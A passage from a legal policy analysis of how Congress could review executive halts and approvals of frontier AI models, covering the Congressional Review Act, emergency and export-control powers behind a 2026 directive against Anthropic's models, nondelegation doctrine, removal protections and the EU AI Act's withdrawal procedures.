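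Through 2025 Congress had never blocked a sale with such a resolution. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan dropped the portable Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019 President Trump used the emergency exception for 22 sales worth about $8 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, then vetoed three resolutions against them.

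Congress has more influence over arms sales than its record of blocking none suggests. Reagan gave up the Stingers, and by custom the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, which lets them press for changes. But the 2019 sales suggest that a determined president can use an emergency exception to bypass congressional review.

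A similar wait could work for approvals of new models, though it would delay each release by another month. The wait makes little sense for an urgent halt, because the dangerous model would stay in use while Congress read the report. Under the Impoundment Control Act, when a president asks Congress to cancel spending, the government may temporarily withhold the money while Congress considers the request. As a compromise, an AI statute could likewise keep a provisional halt in force while Congress considers a longer one.

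### Joint resolutions of disapproval

#### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers, and for roughly 60 days of session, members can use a fast track in the Senate. Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee, debate lasts no more than ten hours, nobody can offer amendments, and a simple majority is enough instead of the usual 60 votes. The president can still veto it. If the resolution becomes law, the rule counts as never having taken effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" without new authority from Congress.

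Congress had cancelled 42 rules under the Congressional Review Act by December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions, including 22 that year. Congress has cancelled at least one more rule in 2026. Presidents have vetoed 17 other resolutions, and Biden issued 11 of those vetoes (Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*). Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025 (Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*), so Congress has cancelled roughly one in 2,500.

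Most of the cancelled rules came from a previous administration. Richard Revesz, who oversaw regulatory review in the Biden White House, explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* that this is because the next Congress gets a fresh period to review any rule issued near the end of a congressional session. Thirteen of the 22 rules cancelled in 2025 were late Biden-era rules of this kind. Presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so the Act does little to restrain the administration that makes a decision.

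The Act also isn't meant to cover orders against one party. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) explains that the Act excludes agency orders, including licensing decisions, and any rule "of particular applicability". The law's sponsors gave export licences and product approvals as examples of what it excludes. On this reading, Congress could not have used the Act against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, and could not use it against the approval or halt of one model. The Act doesn't cover executive orders either.

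It is less clear whether the Act covers the administration's unpublished testing framework. The Act covers general statements of policy even if they bind nobody. When an agency has not submitted a document, members can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether it counts as a rule. If GAO says it does, members can use the fast track. But GAO has excluded some agency documents that carry out a president's own policy, and it might exclude the framework for the same reason.

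Congress has recently stretched these limits. In 2025 it cancelled three federal waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards, although GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. In April 2026 the Senate took up a resolution to overturn a 2023 order that barred mining on about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota. Senator Tina Smith objected that no administration had ever submitted a public land order as a rule, and warned that permits and permit denials could be next. The Senate set her objection aside by 51 votes to 48 (Congress.wiki, *Senate Floor*, 2026) and passed the resolution the next day by 50 to 49 (Bloomberg Government, *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate*, 2026). Trump signed it on 27 April (White House, *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law*, 2026).

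Supporters see this as overdue. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Senate votes to disapprove public land order* (2026) says the vote reasserts Congress's authority over federal land and argues that the government should have submitted the order to Congress. A Senate majority willing to treat a land order as a rule might treat a decision about one AI model the same way. Most courts refuse to review whether Congress or an agency has applied the Act correctly.

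The Act would work badly for that purpose. If Congress cancelled a halt, the ban on reissuing a "substantially the same" rule might prevent officials from halting the model again after they found a new and worse fault. Because the halt would count as never having taken effect, a developer that had defied it might also escape penalty. A purpose-built procedure should make disapproval effective only from the day it becomes law and allow officials to issue a new order based on new facts.

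#### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end a national emergency without the president's signature. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced this legislative veto with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

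Congress should therefore have met more than 90 times by 2024, according to Goitein, but before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto. *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) notes that the Defense Department had already signed contracts that outlasted the emergency. In 2023 President Biden signed the first successful resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it.

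Glass counts 51 emergencies in force in March 2025, the oldest dating from 1979. Failed oversight only partly explains this number. Of the 79 emergencies that presidents had declared by Goitein's count, 72 mainly imposed economic sanctions on foreigners, a practice Congress has long accepted. The border wall emergency is a better test of oversight because most members of both chambers plainly wanted to stop the president and could not.

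Congress can also ignore or suspend the deadlines that bind it. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that an emergency had not ended merely because Congress had skipped the required meetings. In March 2025 the House voted that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies Trump had declared on 1 February to impose tariffs. This suspended the Act's fast-track deadlines, so House leaders did not have to schedule a vote on the tariffs.

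### Expiry unless Congress approves

Congress can avoid the president's veto by making an executive decision temporary and requiring a new law to extend it. An early example is the militia law of 1792. Before President Washington could call out state militias against an insurrection, a judge had to certify that ordinary law enforcement could not suppress it. The law expired after two years. Washington met the law's conditions when he suppressed the Whiskey Rebellion in 1794.

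Canaparo and Larkin (2023), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, recount this history in *The Constitution and Emergencies*. They would cap every emergency a president declares at two years. Goitein would allow 30 days unless Congress approves more. Their politics differ a good deal, but both proposals would stop a president from renewing an emergency indefinitely.

The REINS Act would apply the idea to regulation. A major rule, generally one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, could take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it within 70 session days. The president could put a rule into effect without approval for a single 90-day period, for reasons such as an imminent threat to safety or national security. The House passed versions of the bill five times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate never did, so there is no record of how it would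 work.

Immigration law provides some evidence of how well Congress can review individual cases. In 1948 Congress required both chambers to approve each suspension of deportation. The Court in *Chadha* described this as almost as burdensome as the earlier practice of passing a separate bill for each person, and Congress later replaced it with the one-chamber veto that was used against Chadha. Long halts of frontier models should be much rarer than deportation cases, so Congress could probably vote on each one, though it could hardly vote on every variant of every new model.

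### A 90-day halt and a presidential veto

Suppose the Commerce Secretary halts a model for 90 days, and the statute lets Congress disapprove the order by joint resolution. By day 30 the resolution has passed with 235 of 435 votes in the House and 55 of 100 in the Senate. The president has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, and vetoes it on day 40. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so opponents of the halt are 55 votes short in the House and 12 short in the Senate. The halt runs to day 90, and the Secretary may be able to renew it. If the model earns $10 million a day, the developer loses $900 million even though a majority in each chamber voted to end the halt.

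Now suppose the halt ends by law on day 90 unless a new law extends it. The same 55 senators can end the halt by voting against the extension, because the president can veto a bill but can't make Congress pass one. The president and 34 senators can keep a model offline under the disapproval design, but under the expiry design the president needs a majority in both chambers. This assumes that the statute also provides a fast track for the extension bill. Without one, 41 senators could end a halt by refusing to let the Senate vote.

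A disapproval resolution also adds little when the president agrees with it, because a president who would sign it could normally tell the Secretary to lift the halt. It matters more if a veto would hurt the president politically, or if the power to halt models belongs to an agency the president does not control.

### The European objection

European legislators do not face this problem. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU law can authorise the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts through delegated acts. The law can let either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, stop a delegated act from taking effect by objecting within a set time. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The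 Commission cannot veto the objection.

The AI Act lets the European Commission use delegated acts to change the amount of training computation, now 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three months. In the United States, *Chadha* would prevent either chamber of Congress from blocking such a change alone.

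Objections are rare but do happen. In March 2019 the Council unanimously rejected a Commission list of 23 places with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. One of its complaints was that the process had not respected the listed countries' right to be heard. The affected governments had also lobbied against the list, so the episode suggests both that legislators may insist on fair procedure and that they may give in to pressure.

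A delegated act must be of general application, so neither institution can use an objection to rescue or block one company's model. If the Commission restricts a particular model under the AI Act, the developer can challenge the decision in court. Powell favoured a similar division, in which legislators review general rules and judges review individual cases.

### Reviewing halts and reviewing approvals

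Making halts harder reduces the risk of keeping a safe model off the market, while making approvals harder reduces the risk of releasing a dangerous one. A bill that gave Congress "review of frontier model decisions" without distinguishing between approvals and halts would make both harder, and could easily increase whichever of these risks its sponsors feared more. Much of the effect would depend on what happens to a decision when Congress does not act, since Congress usually doesn't.

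| Design | A halt, if Congress does nothing | An approval, if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Halt continues | Release goes ahead |
| Report and wait | Model stays in use during the wait, then goes offline | Release goes ahead after the wait |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Halt continues | Release goes ahead |
| Expiry unless Congress approves | Halt ends at the deadline | Permission ends at the deadline |

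The president can veto a joint resolution of disapproval, and so preserve a decision made by the president's own officials. A president could therefore keep a company's model offline to punish the company, or keep an unsafe model on sale to help it. The design protects reasonably well against a mistake that nearly everyone can see, but poorly against favouritism by a president whose party holds a third of either chamber.

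Expiry dates make more sense for halts than for approvals, because a halt that has lasted several months begins to look like a lasting policy. Congress could let the courts review the first 90 days of a halt and require a new law to extend it. If approvals also expired, a product used by millions of people would have to be withdrawn whenever Congress was too busy to renew its approval.

Open weights are the main reason to consider a legislative check on approvals, because disapproving a release after the weights are published would achieve almost nothing. A fixed waiting period before publication, perhaps 30 days, would give Congress a chance to act in time. It would also delay harmless releases, so Congress should limit it to the most capable models.

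### Expertise, lobbying, secrets and delay

Few members of Congress could judge whether a jailbreak makes a model more dangerous than its rivals. Supporters of review can answer that members would have the testers' findings and the developer's reply, and that they already vote on weapons, medicines and nuclear power without being experts. This answer is good for questions of value, such as how much risk to accept, but weak for disputed facts. When Congress cancelled the California waivers, it overrode expert advice from GAO and the parliamentarian. Revesz adds that the fast track, with its short debate and ban on amendments, does not encourage careful thought. The developer's hearing and the court's findings should therefore come first, so that members vote on what to do about an established risk.

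Companies would certainly lobby. A laboratory whose rival is offline gains customers every day, so it would have good reason to help members who voted to extend the halt. A single company can have a large stake in a resolution, as Twin Metals did in the Minnesota vote. It had long wanted to mine copper and nickel on land that the order closed. But companies also lobby executive officials, and the public usually learns less about it. Amazon, for example, took its concerns about Fable 5 privately to the Treasury Secretary. A senator's vote is on the record, and voters or reporters can compare it with the senator's donors.

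Congress can review decisions that rest on classified evidence. Its members may see classified material by virtue of their office, and both chambers can debate in closed session. But the executive largely controls what members see, and few of their staff have the clearance to help them assess it. The more serious difficulty is that the public can't tell whether a vote on secret evidence was reasonable. The unclassified summary that a developer needs to reply would also help voters judge the vote.

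Delay is a problem mainly when a halt can't begin or continue without a vote. Canaparo and Larkin reply that Congress can act quickly in a real emergency. It declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it passed a law authorising military force. These examples are only partly reassuring, because almost every member agreed about the danger and could see the damage on the news, whereas a halt might rest on a classified test result that experts dispute.

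Congress may be away when a halt needs its approval. The House held no votes for almost eight weeks between 19 September and 12 November 2025, during a dispute over government funding. A halt that needed approval within 30 days could have lapsed in that time without any member deciding that the model was safe. Counting only days in session toward the deadline would prevent this, but it could keep a safe model offline for months. Congress could instead let a halt continue until ten days after both chambers return, with a limit of perhaps 60 extra days, and let the developer ask a judge to end it sooner.

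## How much power a legislature can delegate, and whether existing laws suffice

Congress doesn't have to vote on each halt if it writes a standard into law and lets officials apply it. Americans have long disagreed about how specific such a standard should be. Some think only elected legislators should decide which dangers justify keeping a product from the public. Others think Congress should set a broad goal and let an agency fill in the details, because it can't predict what models will be able to do in two years. Mark and Scher are closer to the second view, since they list flexible agency rulemaking as an advantage of approval regulation. Three days after the June directive, Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

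The Constitution only slightly limits how much power Congress can delegate to officials. A lawsuit over an AI order is more likely to depend on whether Congress gave officials the power they claim than on that constitutional limit.

### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not hand it to anyone else. But since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to give officials discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935, as a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), points out.

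The latest challenge, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), also failed at the U.S. Supreme Court. It concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for rural areas, poor people, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies have to pay into the fund, but the statute sets no rate. It requires the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount, which for the first quarter of 2022 came to 25.2% of the revenue subject to the charge. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away an unlimited power to tax.

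The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. She read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, so the commission must collect enough to cover the cost of the subsidies and no more. That ceiling would mean little if the commission could subsidise anything, so she also checked that the statute defined who could benefit and which kinds of service qualified. A service had to be affordable, widely used and essential to education, health or safety. The commission could add services as technology changed, but could not change those conditions.

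Kagan also refused to require a numerical limit. Congress could satisfy such a rule by capping the payments at an amount too high to have any effect, such as $5 trillion.

Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. A power that could affect the whole economy requires more guidance than a power to define a grain elevator. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that all three main opinions stressed this proportionality, which lower courts may now develop. Anyone challenging a power to halt frontier models would certainly rely on it. They could probably also count on support from Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, who dissented.

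The case also matters for the private auditors in the FRONTIER Act, because the commission relied on a private company to estimate what the fund would need. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. Four years later it accepted a law under which producers only recommended prices to an agency. Kagan treated the commission's arrangement like the second law. She found it irrelevant how rarely the commission changed the company's figures, because none could take effect without the commission's approval. The FRONTIER Act's auditors should be safe for the same reason, because they give opinions and refer dangers to the Commerce Secretary, who decides what to do. A law that let an auditor block a release on its own would be harder to defend.

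### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. Courts are especially suspicious when officials find a sweeping new power in an old statute that nobody had used that way. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

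The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also ended courts' deference to agencies about what ambiguous statutes mean. Since 1984, courts had generally been required to accept an agency's reasonable reading, even if they thought another was better. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's expertise may still persuade them. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. A court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them.

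The drafters of an AI law can therefore choose whether judges or officials define its terms. Suppose the law allows officials to halt a deployment that poses a "severe cyber risk". If the law leaves the phrase undefined, a judge will decide what it means. If it adds "as the Secretary defines by rule", the judge will ask only whether the Secretary's definition is reasoned and fits the law's words. Letting the Secretary define terms is better for technical thresholds that officials need to update. Leaving the definition to judges is safer for the basic question of which harms count, because an official who decides that also sets the limits of their own power.

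### Could existing law support the June directive?

#### Export controls

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits badly because the letter covered all foreign nationals and identified no military-intelligence use.

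The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a person that they need a licence, which sounds like an is-informed letter. But the provision covers only technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment, and according to Kessler, no interagency review preceded the letter. The government could answer that in 2018 the department asked for public comments on AI as an emerging technology, but it would be hard to argue that this request identified a model released in 2026.

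Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. But a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights are the easiest to control because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault.

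Model outputs are a harder case. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not specify any outputs.

The government's case is weakest on access, at least for foreigners in the United States, because the regulations treat sharing with them as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. The department said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay's counterargument is that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations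 don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not cover it. This is only modest evidence of the law's limits, since one chamber's view in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt published software. The Harvard essay finds this argument plausible, but the company had sold access to its models and had not published the software. This distinction is also a problem for the government, because if giving millions of people access to a model does not publish it, it is hard to see how giving one foreigner access releases it.

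Rozenshtein calls the directive's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Both descriptions seem fair, because the department had a good case for controlling weights but a poor one for cutting off ordinary users, particularly those living in the United States.

Even so, Anthropic might have lost in court. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, licensing and judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, or claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. The company would have to show that officials violated a specific prohibition in the statute. A judge who found the word "release" merely ambiguous would therefore probably have left the directive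 in force.

*Loper Bright* would have been of limited help to Anthropic, because the Court based it largely on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that does not apply to export controls. The Court also relied on judges' traditional duty to interpret the law, so a court might still have interpreted the regulations independently. Anthropic could have brought the question before a court by ignoring the letter and defending itself against a prosecution, but a wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

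A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, because the directive was a new use of export law and affected hundreds of millions of people. The government would reply that Congress plainly gave it power over technology exports and that the directive restricted only two products from one company. It could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

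Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued over the directive on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon to be litigated and are likely to happen again to the same party. The exception applied in *Consumers' Research* because the commission sets a new rate every three months. Legion would have to show that it could reasonably expect to lose access again, which is much harder.

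#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president act against an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the president can prohibit many transactions, including exports, that involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs in 2025. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Act lists nine kinds of action a president can take, and tariffs are not among them. No earlier president had read it as granting that power. Chief Justice John Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine and saw no exception for emergencies or for tariffs' effect on foreign affairs, but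 only two justices joined him on this, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. So the Court has not settled whether the doctrine applies to emergency powers.

The ruling would not help an AI developer much, because the Act expressly allows the president to prohibit exports. Mark and Scher think emergency law may permit restrictions on a dangerous model in a true emergency. A developer would have a stronger argument under the Act's exemption for "informational materials", which protects the exchange of books, films and similar materials. Judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A model's answers are mostly text, and Legion has made a similar argument about Fable 5. The Act also doesn't cover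 purely domestic transactions, so it could not directly stop an American from using an American model.

Ellison (2021), in *Trust the Process?*, applies the reasoning of *Ralls v. CFIUS* to these emergency powers. Under that reasoning, a technology company would get the unclassified reasons for an action and time to respond before the president used the powers against its business. But Ellison doubts that due process alone can restrain a president and, like Goitein, wants each emergency declaration to expire unless Congress votes to extend it.

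#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions.

Before using the Defense Production Act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs otherwise without seriously disrupting that market. Officials might argue that this power lets them "allocate" a model to cyber defenders and deny it to everyone else. Scarcity could be hard to show, because one person's use of a hosted model leaves just as much for everyone else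 unless computing power is short. The officials' real concern would be that the model was too widely available. The Act is more useful for gathering information, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models.

None of these three laws gives officials a clear power to halt a model's deployment to Americans because it is dangerous. Officials can still put pressure on developers. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the June executive order does not address what happens to a company that stays out of the voluntary framework. This leaves agencies room to create incentives, and the framework's standards could later become conditions for selling to the government.

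### Would "imminent catastrophic risk" be definite enough?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly pass the intelligible-principle test. The Supreme Court has upheld statutes that told agencies to regulate in the "public interest" or to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is much more specific, because it sets minimum thresholds for casualties and dollar damage.

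The bill requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling one that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for the first model and 1 for the second. An official could reasonably call either risk material, or neither.

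Courts sometimes narrow a vague statute instead of striking it down. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, four justices concluded that the government could not tighten workplace limits without first finding a significant risk. They thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly too small, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. A court could read "material" in a similar way, but developers would have to wait for a lawsuit to find out. Congress could prevent this delay by requiring the Secretary to publish a rule on what probability is enough for each size of harm.

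The bill's standard for auditors, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, would be more open to challenge if Congress used it to let an agency approve or block models. The standard doesn't specify how to weigh benefits against risk, including how many deaths officials may risk for faster medical research or whether a company's profits count as a benefit. The Court would probably uphold the standard, since it has upheld vaguer ones. But the agency would in effect be deciding how much risk of catastrophe the country should accept, which is the kind of choice that opponents of broad delegation want Congress to make.

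### Flexibility and abuse

Supporters of broad delegation can cite a long history of it. Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Consumers' Research* lists delegations going back to 1789, including a 1794 law that let the president stop ships from leaving port "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". A standard for a halt could hardly be broader. Supporters can also point out that Congress is slow compared with developers, who have released several new models since the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

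But the 1794 law let the president impose an embargo only while Congress was out of session, and any embargo ended 15 days after Congress met again.

Later emergency laws show what can happen when such limits are missing or weak. Ellison describes how presidents used a First World War statute on trading with the enemy for purposes such as closing banks and, during the Korean War, seizing property. Congress passed the 1977 emergency powers Act to restrain them, but its limits weakened over time, and courts mostly deferred to the president. In April 2025 Trump raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs more than ten months later. If a court took that long to overturn a halt on a frontier model, the model would probably be obsolete by then.

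Congress may also find it hard to take power back. Gorsuch observed in June that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power over regulation. That is a good reason to start with a narrow power, since a president is much less likely to veto a later bill that expands that power.

The communications statute in *Consumers' Research* suggests a reasonable compromise. Congress could define the harms that justify a halt, as it defined the conditions for a subsidy in that statute, and let an agency update the list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. The agency could then respond to a new kind of cyberattack without new legislation, but it could not halt models because of their political answers.

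### Designing for speed and accountability

*Energy Emergencies* (Stein 2020), a study of emergency energy powers, concludes that Congress can often get both speed and accountability by giving expert agencies a larger role in the decision. Those agencies have the technical knowledge, and requiring them to take part makes it harder for a president to invent an emergency. Congress often gives emergency powers to the president alone because it assumes that procedure would slow the response, which Stein disputes.

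A 2015 law on attacks on the electric grid shows how a legislature can delegate emergency power within limits. The president must identify the emergency in writing and promptly notify Congress. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. Each order expires within 15 days unless the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary. Congress also required the Energy Department to write its procedures in advance, after taking public comments.

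An AI law could copy this. Before any crisis, the Commerce Department could hold its comment period and settle what evidence an order needs, whom officials must contact at each laboratory and how a developer can reply. When a crisis came, officials could follow those published rules and issue an order within an hour. They would still have to decide some questions at the time, such as whether a new capability is dangerous, but they would no longer have the usual excuse for improvising the procedure.

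Sharing power between the president and an agency protects developers less if the president can fire the agency's head for disagreeing. Stein wrote when Congress could still limit the president's power to fire some agency heads.

### Can Congress create an independent regulator?

Congress used to protect the members of regulatory commissions by allowing the president to remove them only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who exercise that power must answer to the president. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of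 the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

An AI commission has no such history. If it made binding rules for developers or ordered them to withdraw models, it would exercise executive power, as the Federal Trade Commission does. A president who wanted a rival's model offline, or a friend's model approved, could fire commissioners until the rest agreed. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to halt models to the Commerce Secretary, whom any president can dismiss, so it never provided for this kind of independence.

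Roberts thought that presidential control makes government more accountable because voters know whom to blame. That is a serious argument for a decision as important as halting a frontier model, but it works only if officials publish their orders and reasons, because voters can't blame a president for a halt they never hear about. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left unclear what would happen to lower officials, possibly including the head of a government testing office, and to civil servants.

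The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present or more than a simple majority of votes. These rules can leave a commission unable to act. If a five-member AI commission needs four votes and the president fires two members, the other three can do nothing until the Senate confirms a replacement. Meanwhile, new models are held up if the law requires approval before release, and a dangerous model stays online if it doesn't.

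The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress can therefore require the testers to send their written findings to the developer and to Congress before the Secretary decides. The president could still replace the Secretary, but the new one would have to explain in public why the testers were wrong. For decisions that need independence from the president, Congress can require officials to persuade a federal judge, whom the president cannot fire.

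## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China decide

European Union law already covers much of what American reformers want Congress to settle, including who may halt a model and how its developer can respond. Developers can release a model in the EU without permission, but officials can later have it withdrawn. Britain has no law designed to stop a release, although ministers have asked Parliament for powers that could have a similar effect on some customers. In China, a company must register a public AI service before launching it.

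| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | The European Commission | Nobody under an AI-specific law; ministers want powers over suppliers to critical services | The national internet regulator and its provincial offices |
| Test | "Necessary and appropriate"; for an urgent ban, an apparent breach of the AI Act and a risk of serious damage | National security, under the proposed powers | Published content standards and officials' own assessment |
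| Chance to reply first | At least ten working days, except in an emergency | Not guaranteed to the supplier | Informal, while the service waits to launch |
| Written reasons | Yes | Possibly kept from the supplier | Clearly required only for an incomplete algorithm filing |
| Appeal | EU courts | Judicial review | A higher authority or a court |
| Known use against a frontier model | None | None | Routine, before launch |

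### The European Union

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026) and does so through its AI Office. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

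#### From a request for documents to a recall

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, but it must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 goes further and lets it evaluate the model if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by alerting the Commission.

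The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the weights, the source code and everything else the developer's own employees can see. If it appoints outside experts, it must check at least the previous 12 months for contracts between them and the developer. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent.

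The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. It can therefore publish its whole procedure and still keep its tests secret, which weakens the argument that the American framework has to stay private.

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to halt a model. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is much harsher. A court would probably fill part of the gap by applying the general rule that EU measures must be proportionate.

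Before making any of these requests, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic made similar promises to the Commerce Department in June, but under the AI Act they would have become part of a formal legal decision.

#### A ban before a hearing

Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights as companies whose products fail an ordinary EU market check. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal, and give the company at least ten working days to reply before they act. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In *Hodel*, the US Supreme Court approved much the same sequence for dangerous coal mines.

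The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (that the developer seems, at first sight, to have broken the Act) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It could use this power to stop a launch or to halt a model already on sale.

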